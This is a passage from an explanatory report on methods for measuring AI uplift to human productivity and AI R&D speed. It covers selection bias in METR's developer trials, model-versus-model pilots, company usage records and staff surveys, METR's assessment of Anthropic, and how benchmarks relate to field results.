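TFD then split the tasks by whether developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks that met this threshold and by 5% on the rest. The difference is in the direction METR's explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence because TFD chose the threshold partly because it gave a large difference, and didn't calculate how uncertain that difference is. The threshold also favours long tasks. A ten-hour task with an expected saving of 10% meets it, while a 50-minute task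 that AI is expected to finish in five minutes doesn't.

TFD fitted a model that estimates a separate effect of AI for each developer. The average effect was a 7% cut in time, and the largest was 25%, or a speed-up of 1.33x. Such models pull each estimate towards the average, which protects against flukes but can also understate the effect for a developer who really does gain far more than the others.

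TFD then made a rough estimate of what the trial might have found without selection, deliberately leaning towards a large effect. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that they resemble the most favourable cases in the data:

- For the missing tasks, TFD adds the seven-point difference between the two groups of tasks to the average effect, then averages the result with the original figure. This gives a cut of about 10%.
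- For the missing developers, TFD does the same with the largest individual effect, 25%, and gets about 29%.
- The average of the two results is a cut of about 20%, equivalent to a speed-up of 1.25x.

TFD doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess, and the true effect could be larger, because the missing tasks may lie outside the range of the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, and averaging effects between 5% and 25% can't capture the influence of many such tasks. On the other hand, the share of tasks that were missing was probably less than half. The reanalysis shows that moderate selection could hide an effect several times larger than the measured one, but it can't establish whether this happened.

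Researchers could make a better correction if developers logged the tasks they withhold, with forecasts. In the example of the 100 tasks, the study still includes ten of the 40 tasks with a 5x speed-up. If researchers knew that developers had withheld three similar tasks for each of those ten, they could count each of the ten four times and recover the true 1.72x. This works only if the withheld tasks resemble the submitted ones, and it fails once developers withhold every task of a certain kind, because the study then has none of that kind to reweight.

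### Keeping a control arm without AI

METR is considering several new designs. Some keep the comparison with unaided work but try to make that work more bearable, for instance by paying participants more or running shorter, more intense experiments.

Higher pay should bring back some of the missing developers and tasks, but it becomes expensive as AI improves. In the hypothetical price table, recruiting the developer with a 5x speed-up would take more than $333 an hour, over twice METR's original rate. Most people can put up with a two-day experiment without AI more easily than one lasting several months. Researchers can also supervise a short experiment more closely, so fewer control tasks should go unfinished. But a task that takes 20 hours without AI doesn't fit into two days, so a short study tends to leave out some of the work where AI may help most.

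Researchers could also assign tasks with unequal odds, an option that METR doesn't list. If only one task in ten has to be done without AI, the developer with a 5x speed-up loses 29% of their usual output instead of two thirds. Submitting a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it is also less risky, because its expected time falls from 11 hours to 3.8. But the estimate is less precise. With 80 control tasks and 720 with AI, the interval is about 1.7 times as wide as with 400 of each.

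Another option on METR's list is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then have less reason to hold tasks back, because AI use is no longer decided at random for each task. Those with AI can also organise their whole working day around it, which they can't do if they lose it for half their tasks.

But METR expects this design to worsen selection bias among developers. Someone with a 5x speed-up who is assigned to the control arm loses 80% of their usual output for the whole study. If such people drop out after assignment, those who remain in the control arm will tend to be people who never gained much from AI, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. This is more damaging than if the dropouts had never joined.

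Randomising developers also gives a less precise result, because differences between them no longer cancel out. METR's trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If a tenth of the unexplained variation in task times comes from differences between developers, randomising them requires 1 + (14 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.3 times as many tasks for the same precision. METR could make up for that by recruiting more developers, but it is short of developers willing to work without AI.

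### Fixed tasks

Developers can't withhold tasks that the researchers choose. METR could go back to this simpler design, which Peng and colleagues used for their web-server experiment, but the result may not apply to the work people would have chosen themselves. The design still requires people to work without AI, although it is easier to ask them to do that for a single afternoon than for half of their job.

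*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI instead of measuring it, so that researchers would only pay people to do the tasks with the latest AI. Its example is a basic interpreter for JavaScript (a program that runs code written in that language), which it estimates would have taken a programmer 80 hours without AI in 2022. With 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. Using experts in a field such as AI research or cybersecurity might cost ten times as much, and having two or three people do each task would cost more still.

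Estimating how long a task would take without AI removes the control arm and its problems, but any error in the estimate carries over to the measured speed-up. If an interpreter is estimated to take 80 hours by hand but would really take 40, someone who builds it in one hour has a speed-up of 40x, not 80x. METR's developers sometimes misjudged the time needed for even small jobs in familiar code by a factor of two or more.

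The error cancels out when researchers compare two models on the same task. If people need two hours for the interpreter with an old model and one hour with a new one, the new model makes them twice as fast, however long the job would take without AI. Researchers who only want this comparison don't need to measure the unaided time.

### A new model against an older one

METR has tried such a comparison in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning means giving an already trained model some further training).

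People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, so the central estimate of the speed-up from the newer model is 1.8x.

The design avoids most of the problems in the late-2025 trial. Every participant has a capable model, so people who refuse to work without AI can still take part. Participants can't withhold the task. Because the script's running time is the score, researchers can compare the quality of the results as well as the time taken. Counting active human time gives participants a clear rule for the hours when only an agent is working. However, it leaves out how long the agents ran and what the computing cost. The older-model arm takes eight hours per person, while a control arm without AI might need weeks to reach the same level.

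In terms of Cunningham's curves, the pilot compares the human time needed to reach one fixed score. The ratio could be different at another score, and it doesn't measure how much better the final results were. People with Fable 5 may have gained little in their remaining 3.6 hours if the first few improvements to the script are easy and later ones are hard to find. But if they found a much better approach, the final difference could be large even though the ratio at the earlier score was only 1.8x.

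The pilot covers a single task that suits current models, because a program can run the script and immediately check whether it got faster. Choosing which experiment to run offers no such feedback, and the models in METR's and Epoch AI's expert-graded tests were much weaker at that kind of work. The 1.8x result is therefore better evidence that the method works than of how much Fable 5 speeds up research in general.

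Even a large study of this type would measure the progress from one model to the next, not the total effect of AI. For a given task and level of quality, the two are related by

speed-up of new model over no AI = speed-up of old model over no AI × speed-up of new model over old

If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast on this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 makes them 2.7x as fast, but if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9x, Fable 5 makes them 1.6x as fast. The pilot is equally compatible with both. METR's 0.84x from early 2025 can't stand in for the missing comparison between Opus 4.6 and unaided work, because it comes from different tasks, people and models.

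Researchers could follow progress over several years by repeating the comparison with each new model and multiplying the results. Three successive gains of 1.8x would make 5.8x, but the errors would multiply too. If each study had a standard error of 0.12 on the logarithmic scale, the interval would run from about 1.4x to 2.3x for a single gain of 1.8x, and from about 3.9x to 8.8x for all three together.

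People may also come to refuse to work with an older model, though less readily than they refuse to work without AI. On a task like the one in the pilot, someone using Opus 4.6 works at 56% of the speed they would have with Fable 5. That is much easier to accept than dropping to 20% of one's speed, as a developer does after losing a 5x speed-up, but the loss grows with every new release. Researchers would have to keep replacing the older model with a more recent one, and each replacement adds another link, with its own error, to the chain.

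## What can records of everyday AI use show without a control group?

People who refuse to work without AI still leave records of how they use it. Logs, transcripts and staff surveys therefore cover the heavy users and the tasks that were missing from METR's late-2025 trial, and companies already collect many of these records. But estimating what AI changed requires assuming what would have happened without it.

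### Tasks that agents finish on their own

OpenAI has published unusually detailed records of this kind. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two task types to the three OpenAI highlights.

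| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company judged success. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents and decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

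Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 agent tasks as uncertain and 46% of the other 70 as completed. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The 46% figure is too high if the uncertain cases are mostly unnoticed failures. An AI judge may also be too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's was when it graded freelance projects.

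Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise in the completion rate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Suppose the agents' completion rates stay at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for tasks that involve writing code for running models. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to three fifths, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57%, nearly as large an increase as the one OpenAI reported, without any change in the agents.

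A shift in the mix of tasks may have raised the overall success rate. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two types of task in the table that agents complete most often. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more ambitious work, which would have lowered the rate. OpenAI's models improved a good deal over these months, which probably explains much of the increase. Monthly success rates for each type of task would show how much.

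The figures also don't measure how useful the agents were. An agent that needed one sentence of advice to finish a day's work isn't counted as completing it alone, and in the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention. But a success doesn't show that anyone saved time, because the researcher still had to explain the task and check the result.

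OpenAI's other records mostly measure how much people use AI. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers also ran more experiments, but the company had more computing power to run them on. Records of requests for help come closer to measuring a change in how people work. Researchers posted fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people who needed help with their experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. The decline is good evidence that people ask agents first, but not that the agents' answers are as good.

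Google has released less information. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process. From a chart that covers only one period, Naam estimates that Google's agents complete internal tasks about nine minutes long 80% of the time. According to Infobae, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, so the two figures don't show which company's agents do more.

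### What a transcript leaves out

Transcripts of coding sessions show what the person asked for and what the agent did, so they can be used to estimate the time saved on each task. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng describes trying this in February 2026 with 5,305 sessions from METR technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. She treats the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain.

A made-up example shows why such an estimate tends to be too high. In a 40-hour week, an engineer spends 10 hours in sessions with an agent, doing work that would take 30 hours by hand. The engineer works without AI for the remaining 30 hours.

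- In the sessions alone, the speed-up is 30 ÷ 10, or 3x.
- The whole week's work would have taken 60 hours by hand instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.5x.
- Suppose half of the by-hand time in the sessions, 15 hours, is for extra charts and small tools that the engineer would never have made without AI and values at only 5 hours of ordinary work. The week is then worth 50 hours of unaided work, a gain of 1.25x.

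A transcript contains only the work people chose to use AI for, which is probably the work where AI helps most. It can't show whether the rest of their week's work went any faster.

Whether the estimate is an upper bound depends on how long the work would have taken by hand, which nobody observed. If the work in the sessions would have taken 60 hours instead of 30, the speed-up in those sessions was 6x, and the supposed upper limit of 3x is too low. Transcripts also miss help from outside the coding agent, such as a chatbot conversation that stops someone from pursuing a bad idea. An upper bound from transcripts is therefore most useful for rejecting claims of very large speed-ups, provided the time estimates have been checked against tasks that people did by hand.

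### Asking the staff

Staff surveys cover the whole job, including the parts that leave no transcript, but respondents have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

In its May 2026 survey of AI users, METR found a median self-reported speed-up of 3x, while the medians for the value of people's work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed figures to be higher. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

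The answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because someone who overestimates AI's benefits can do so on every question. Respondents also gave their estimates for March 2025 from memory, a year later. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, including the comparatively low answers from its own staff.

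Companies use surveys like these to judge how close they are to dangerous levels of acceleration. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers, and heavy users aren't typical staff. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the answers were inflated but objected that Anthropic had published very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

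OpenAI asked members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, rather than how much faster they felt. According to iXBT, 101 people took part. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

If a team's output were proportional to its size, the 40% answer would mean that six people with these agents achieve as much as ten without them, so the agents would multiply output per person by 1.67. If output grew only with the square root of team size, the agents would multiply the team's output by 1.29. The answer also depends on what people imagined using instead of the agents, and on whether they considered the disruption of a sudden change.

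A smaller OpenAI poll suggests a larger gain. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer's help. If an extra engineer would double a researcher's output, the new model at least doubles output relative to the 2024 model. But an engineer who needs a lot of supervision might add much less. Choices like these are easier to picture than a speed-up, though they are still opinions about a hypothetical situation.

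### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better information when it examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

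The main public evidence is the 1.9x increase in the growth rate of the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI benchmark index. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for uncertainty in the growth rates before and after October 2025. It doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures progress badly or that the earlier rate is the wrong comparison.

The slope depends on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated 1.7x in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because it had newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone could also support a different account, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Inside access is a real advantage here because outsiders could not see the unreleased models.

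METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress was twice the old rate with AI and would have been 1.2 times the old rate without it, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

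Naam reads the public record differently. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and he thinks part of Anthropic's progress was catching up with its competitors. The cause is also hard to infer from timing. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress had accelerated earlier, around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, which suggests that a new training method can speed up progress too.

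The much larger staff estimates, up to 12x, came from informal Slack polls of people using the best internal model. According to The Indian Express, they were double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR discounted them because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed grows with labour speed to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a true 12x gain for every researcher would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's whole plausible range. Progress that is 1.7 times as fast needs a gain of only about 2.5x. This is a rough check on the polls, since the formula is uncertain and AI was already giving some help before October 2025.

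Despite METR's access, its main outcome is still a benchmark index, with the usual bias towards tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

METR says its estimate could be too high or too low, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces its reasons in German. The estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow or if METR underrates causes other than AI. It may be too low if growth has sped up again very recently, and METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

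OpenAI's rate of improvement is similarly hard to compare with Epoch AI's. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index from August 2025, while Epoch AI has measured 14 points a year since late 2024. The 17% difference may not reflect an acceleration, because the two indexes combine different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own index, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) points out.

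The exact figure matters because Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it is reached. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. An estimate of 1.9x, with an interval that extends well below and well above 2x, is too uncertain to show whether they have reached it since. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have reached it already.

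Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the reasoning, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it. But even people who saw the evidence could interpret it in several ways, and Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The 80% is therefore best treated as the judgement of well-informed people, and the 1.9x as a measurement of something narrower.

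### Do internal records refute the time horizon?

Naam thinks company records show that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in company data with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The company figures are nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

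Naam estimated the long horizons in this comparison from scores on a capability index, not from METR measurements. He used a rule of thumb that about five points double the 80% horizon. A modest error in the score or the rule could change the ratio by a factor of two, but it couldn't easily explain the full ratio of 33. That ratio corresponds to five doublings, or 25 points, which is about a year and a half of progress at the rate OpenAI reports for its own index.

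The two sides also measure different things:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's task records |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Researchers, in the course of their work |
| What counts as success | A program accepts the result | An AI classifier finds that the agent did what the researcher wanted |
| Where human times come from | Mostly skilled people new to the task, with some estimates | Estimates |
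| What the agent receives | A task that METR designed for automatic scoring | Whatever the researcher asked for |

Differences in the human times could explain much of the gap. Naam accepts that an expert in an area may be up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers METR pays. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's code, a tenfold correction reduces the ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the remaining gap is equivalent to six or seven months of progress. But ten is the top of the range, and it isn't clear whose working speed OpenAI's estimates represent.

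An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on well-made tasks, but in a company 15% of tasks of every length fail because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke. The model now reaches 80% only on tasks it would otherwise complete 94% of the time, so its 80% horizon falls from an hour to 12 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only from five hours to 3.3. If such problems spoiled more than a fifth of the tasks, the model would have no 80% horizon.

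Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is meant to correct for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The adjusted figure is a fairer measure of the model's ability, but an employer can't remove all of those problems from real work, so the unadjusted figure is more relevant to someone deciding what to delegate today.

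The remaining differences don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. Researchers may delegate tasks they expect the agent to manage, which makes the company's figures look better, or they may keep quick jobs for themselves and delegate the awkward ones. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the organisation, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might in a year or two. He also warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They were similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual display.

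Kwa wrote this ten months before Naam's article, but it answers part of Naam's argument. A ratio of 33 or 41 between a benchmark and a company's daily work is within the range that METR had already found between kinds of task. Naam is right that nobody should read an extrapolated horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over to AI, but the ratio doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

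His claim about growth is harder to assess because it depends on the success rate he chose. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a rough estimate, assuming each task's length is the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
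| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest trend but faster than the six or seven months Lee was using in April. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Each month has only two data points, so the curve would fit them perfectly even if it were the wrong curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of task lengths used to fit it. Even so, the same records can clearly support both Naam's slow growth and a fairly fast trend.

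Better models could produce this pattern if they solved many more of the long tasks while vague requests and broken tools kept causing failures on short ones. Researchers could also produce it by responding to better agents with harder tasks of every length. The monthly averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI could do so by giving its October agents a sample of the March tasks, with the same instructions and the same judge.

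## How can benchmarks and field studies be used together?

A benchmark produces results within days, while a field study takes months. The obvious way to combine them is to use a field study to learn how benchmark scores relate to results in real work, then rely on the benchmark until the next study. This works only if the scores predict those results, which few researchers have tested directly. It is easier to test whether benchmarks predict one another.

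### Benchmarks that imitate paid work

Leaderboards now include "economic" benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether these measure something that academic benchmarks miss, using a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Both main analyses used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

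The first test used factor analysis, which identifies groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. If paid work required a distinct ability, the four economic benchmarks should form a separate group after the analysis accounts for what all twelve benchmarks share. One general factor dominated, and the four did not form a separate group. About half of the general factor's variation followed the models' release dates.

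In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their average and then three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors 81%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero, so on this test the benchmarks measure more than a single general ability.

The tests give different results because their thresholds are very different. For the structural test, a second factor had to reach a strength of 1.57, the level that random data of the same size could produce, and it reached only 0.91. The predictive test requires only an improvement that is reliably above zero. That improvement also depends on the statistical method, appearing with linear models but reversing with tree-based ones. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks at least as much, so the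 gain isn't evidence of a separate ability for paid work.

A buyer therefore learns little from a GDPval score that a general index doesn't already show. But much of the 77% comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window, where that trend can't raise the figure. Neither test used any outcome from real work, so even perfect agreement among all twelve benchmarks wouldn't show that they predict what an employer gets.

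### Rankings last longer than scores

A model's score and its rank support different claims. Paul found in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that rewording 264,761 questions hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) stayed above 0.9, so more than 95% of pairs of models kept their order. Scores fell much more when successor benchmarks changed the structure of the tasks. They dropped from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, although the SWE-bench ranking stayed the same.

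If one model beats another on SWE-bench Verified, it is reasonable to expect it to do better on SWE-bench Pro too, but not to conclude from a 94% score that it can fix 94% of bugs. The ARC-AGI drop supports only the point about scores, because models that all score close to zero can't be ranked reliably.

Rewording the questions on a saturated test can also recover some signal. Paul found two models that both scored 100% but differed about fortyfold in how sensitive they were to paraphrase.

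Model rankings on public tasks don't always hold on private ones. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data to AI developers, extended GDPval with tasks it keeps private. Of the five models it lists, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public version (78.6%) and the highest on the private one (65.3%). Six of the ten pairs of models changed order. On the public version, the other four models were within 1.5 points of one another, so some reordering was likely, but Fable 5 was almost six points behind the next model. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, also reports unstable rankings when competitions for AI agents moved from public to hidden tasks, and proposes replacing average scores with a measure of how well rank on known tasks predicts rank on new ones.

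Paul's result is therefore most reliable for new questions of the same kind. Ordinary work differs from benchmark questions much more than paraphrases of those questions do.

### Better models in the same hands

Even a correct ranking of models doesn't show how much people gain by switching to a better one. To test that, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or none. Most were recruited through an online research platform. Tasks such as revising a report or analysing an experiment took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

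Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%, while the time horizons METR measured grew at least threefold a year over much of the same period. The two figures are compatible, and they show that a large gain in what models can do alone may shorten a half-hour task only slightly.

The 8% figure is uncertain. Its p-value of about 0.04 implies an interval from just above zero to roughly 15%. Merali also placed the group without AI at month zero, so part of the slope may come from having any AI at all rather than a newer model. The cut was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but only 4.8% for tasks that needed several steps with other software, and the smaller figure could be chance. Participants had only a chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's coding agents.

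More surprisingly, better models didn't improve the quality of the work people handed in. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, graders gave the strongest ones more than 6 out of 7, but people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse. A benchmark of the models alone would have shown steady progress.

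This may not hold in other jobs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators, found that using models trained with ten times the computing power improved the translators' speed by 12.3% and also raised their grades. Researchers have to measure the link between a model's ability and its usefulness for each kind of work.

Researchers can run a benchmark and an experiment on the same kind of work, as Nadgir and colleagues did with the reproduction of published results. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 97.4% of the benchmark tasks. In the experiment, people used the same model and software on 20 papers, not all of which were known to be reproducible, and the agent finished without human help in 19 of 25 sessions, or 76%. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from 57% to 89%, but even the top of that range is below the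 benchmark score. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark checks for a correct answer and the experiment had no answer key.

### What medicine learned about quick substitutes

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades by using surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for slower outcomes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) uses blood pressure as its standard example. Patients don't notice when their blood pressure falls, but trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood-pressure drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

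Correlation with a slow outcome isn't enough to make a quick measure a reliable substitute for it. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but raised the risk of sudden death. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes how regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. About ten years later, pooled trials and a six-year study of 4,447 patients showed no reduction in cardiovascular risk and more hospital admissions for heart failure. The same article reports that trials using a surrogate measure as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%.

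These failures can happen when a drug affects the patient by routes that bypass the surrogate. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* therefore warns that a surrogate's acceptability depends partly on how the drug works, so evidence from one class of drugs may not carry over to another.

A link between benchmark scores and field results found in one generation of AI models may not hold for the next, just as a link between a lab measure and patient outcomes may not hold for a new class of drug. Suppose trials showed that every ten-point gain on a coding benchmark had saved developers 5% of their time. The next model gains ten points by trying many more approaches, but its patches are longer and harder to review, so developers save no time. This is a version of Schmon's argument about benchmarks and systems. Something like this scenario may already have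 happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's benchmark index but not on its office tasks.

### How much evidence a substitute needs

Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, works out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* what it would take for a product team to release a change because it improved an automatic test score, without an experiment on users. Across many past product changes, the change in the score has to predict the change in what users do, and it isn't enough for the test to agree with human graders or rank models correctly.

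Noise makes this hard to establish. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the test explains 60% of the variation in true effects, but errors in both the test and the measured effects make it appear to explain only 24%. A correction can recover the true figure if there is data on enough past changes. In simulations with 100 past changes, one in five release rules exceeded its 5% target for letting through useless or harmful changes. With 400 past changes, only 6% of the rules did.

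Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the score predicts nothing, but when he pools them, the score appears to explain 81% of the variation. Pooling trials from programming and biology could have the same effect if programming had both larger benchmark gains and larger real gains.

His only real data come from the news site Upworthy, which tested headlines on its readers. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 tests, these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The ratings were precise enough that noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. It was weak because clicks measured something other than clarity. Under the rule, Upworthy could have skipped the experiment only if a headline gained 134 points, which is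 impossible on a 100-point scale.

Once a company starts to skip experiments, it stops collecting the data that would show if benchmark scores no longer predicted experimental results. Schultzberg's remedy is to keep running experiments on a random sample of the changes that passed the benchmark.

In a proposal published by METR (2026), Righetti suggests validating benchmarks with large trials about every six months. Running trials on a fixed schedule, rather than only when a benchmark score looks alarming, would let developers check whether models with reassuring scores are in fact harmless.

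But two trials a year will not produce a reliable formula for converting scores into uplift. After five years there would be only ten results, from models that work quite differently. A trial could supply more results at little extra cost by including several models of different strength, as Merali's did, but dividing the participants among the models would make each estimate less precise. In the near term, such trials are better suited to detecting a large divergence between benchmark scores and practical results than to measuring their relationship exactly.

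### The designs side by side

| Design | Cost | Delay | Repeatability | Headroom | Realism | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A few dollars to thousands per model, once built | Hours to days | High | None once scores reach the maximum | Low | Developers train on similar tasks |
| Expert-graded tasks | Experts' time for every model | Days to weeks | Fair, with the same graders | Large at present | Medium to high | Graders' preferences and the choice of tasks |
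| Experiment on set tasks | Thousands to millions of dollars | Weeks to over a year | Fair, but needs new participants | Large for time, limited for success rates | Medium | Artificial tasks and stand-in participants |
| Field experiment | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Months | Low, because people and their work change | No upper limit on speed-up | High | Heavy users and their best tasks are missing |
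| Deployment records | Low for whoever holds the data | Days to months | High for counts, but the mix of tasks shifts | No fixed limit | Very high | No control group |

The cost of running a benchmark depends mostly on the model. For a test with 91 knowledge-work tasks, The Decoder reports costs from about $0.04 to over $31 per task, so a full run costs between about $4 and $2,800.

In METR's first developer trial, Becker and colleagues paid for 246 tasks of two hours on average at $150 an hour:

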